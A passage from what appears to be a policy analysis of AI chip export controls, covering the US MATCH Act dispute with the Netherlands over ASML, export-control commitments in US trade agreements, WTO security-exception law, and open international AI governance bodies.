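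The bill covers immersion DUV machines and the servicing of machines already in China. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a servicing ban would gradually reduce what Chinese factories can make with equipment they already own. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk.

Dutch ministers were in Washington in June 2026 to discuss the bill (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026), around the time the Netherlands signed the Pax Silica declaration. By November the Dutch government was objecting in public, calling the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

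On November 26, foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that he was trying to stop the MATCH Act with help from France, Germany and the European Commission. If Congress passes it, the Dutch government plans to ask the US government not to enforce it, and would consider countermeasures with the EU. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) relays these plans from Reuters. It appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in showing the allies divided. The allies do disagree about the bill, and in early December the Dutch parliament sent Congress a letter arguing that the United States risks undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026).

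Supporters of the bill have a reasonable case on substance. The bloc's lead over China depends on keeping China from making advanced chips in quantity, and American toolmakers lose sales with little benefit to security if a foreign competitor can fill the orders. But Washington is asking the Netherlands to give up billions of dollars in Chinese business while allowing Nvidia to sell H200s there. Washington could persuade the Dutch more easily if both countries accepted limits on their sales to China.

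The Netherlands cannot veto American policy the way it could have vetoed an exception in CoCom. Its main leverage is that American chip companies need ASML's best machines, which nobody else makes. A fight would hurt both sides, so a negotiated limit on servicing seems more likely to last than a deadline set by Congress.

### Promises in trade and technology agreements

Washington has also sought cooperation on export controls in bilateral agreements. Its October 2025 trade agreement with Malaysia contains some of the strongest language. If the United States restricts imports from a third country for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia "shall adopt or maintain a measure with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. Malaysia also promises to cooperate with Washington on exports of sensitive technology and to keep its companies from undermining American export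 controls. Cambodia's agreement contains similar promises.

The word "shall" indicates a binding duty, but such an agreement binds the two governments only once it is in force, and each must first complete its own legal procedures. A breach of the duty to cooperate would also be hard to prove, since a government can cooperate and still approve a sale that Washington dislikes.

Malaysia agreed not to ban or set quotas on exports of critical minerals and rare earths to the United States, according to Mintz. The United States made no matching commitment to keep selling chips to Malaysia, and thirteen months later BIS added Malaysia to the countries that need a license for them.

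The Technology Prosperity Deals that the United States signed with Britain, Japan and South Korea in the fall of 2025 are memoranda on joint research, AI and the protection of sensitive technology. They create no legal obligations and mainly give officials a reason to meet. Kilcrease and Gertz drafted export-control duties for the USMCA that would bind Canada and Mexico, but these remain a proposal.

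### Are selective chip exports legal under WTO rules?

World Trade Organization (WTO) members have promised not to discriminate against one another, but an AI bloc deliberately favors some countries over others. Under Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, a member that gives one country an advantage, including in export formalities, must give it to all other members. Article XI forbids most export restrictions other than taxes. An American exporter can ship a thousand H100s to Japan without a license but needs one to ship them to Kuwait, though both countries are WTO members.

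The United States would defend this under Article XXI, the security exception. It allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action falls into one of three categories:

- It concerns nuclear materials.
- It concerns trade in weapons, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military.
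- The government takes it during a war or another emergency in international relations.

The United States has long argued that the words "it considers" leave the whole judgment to the government invoking the exception, but WTO panels, which decide disputes between members, have disagreed. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, the panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It then gave Russia wide discretion over what was necessary, as long as the measures were plausibly connected to the emergency. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defense of tariffs on steel and aluminum, and the United States refused to accept the rulings.

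By this standard, the United States could make a plausible case for refusing advanced chips to China, whose military could use them. A license requirement for Singapore is harder to justify, but it is still defensible because chips could reach the Chinese military indirectly. The exemption for American-owned data centers in Singapore would be the hardest to justify. BIS could reply that it can punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. A panel might still ask why a Japanese owner, whose government has similar controls, should need a license when an American one does not.

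Renting chips or using a model over a network is closer to trade in services, which has a separate WTO agreement with its own rule against discrimination and a similar security exception. Commitments under that agreement vary more from country to country.

China began a WTO case against the American chip controls in December 2022, but is unlikely to get a ruling that binds Washington. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. A government that loses before a panel can therefore prevent a final decision by appealing.

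The allies are more exposed to a legal challenge than the United States is. China, the EU and Japan have all joined an arrangement that decides appeals among its participants by arbitration, while the United States has stayed out. If China challenged the Dutch or Japanese equipment controls, the case could therefore reach a final ruling. But China would have to weigh the risk that a panel would accept the security defense, which would make the controls look more legitimate.

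### Bodies open to every country

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's capabilities and risks, and set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is open to all UN members, whereas a bloc's founders choose who can join. Its first meetings were planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can allocate chips or order a government to do anything. Members of Pax Silica give up nothing by taking part, and countries outside every bloc can at least help decide what is discussed.

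China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is also meant to be open to all countries. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai in July 2025 and presented it partly as a way for developing countries to share in AI. WAICO could appeal to governments that the United States has put on a license list, but China makes too few AI chips to supply many other countries with frontier-scale data centers. It can more easily share open-weight models, which anyone can already download without joining WAICO.

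As in Wassenaar, Russia can block decisions in other open bodies that decide by consensus. In November 2026, a conference in Geneva on a UN weapons convention failed to start treaty negotiations on AI weapons after Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The participants agreed instead to work on an "instrument" whose legal status is undecided.

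Two days earlier, on November 19, Presidents Xi, Putin and Trump had met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. According to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), its four points cover UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum, the limits of international criminal courts, and nuclear weapons. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI. The American rule on remote access took effect the same day.
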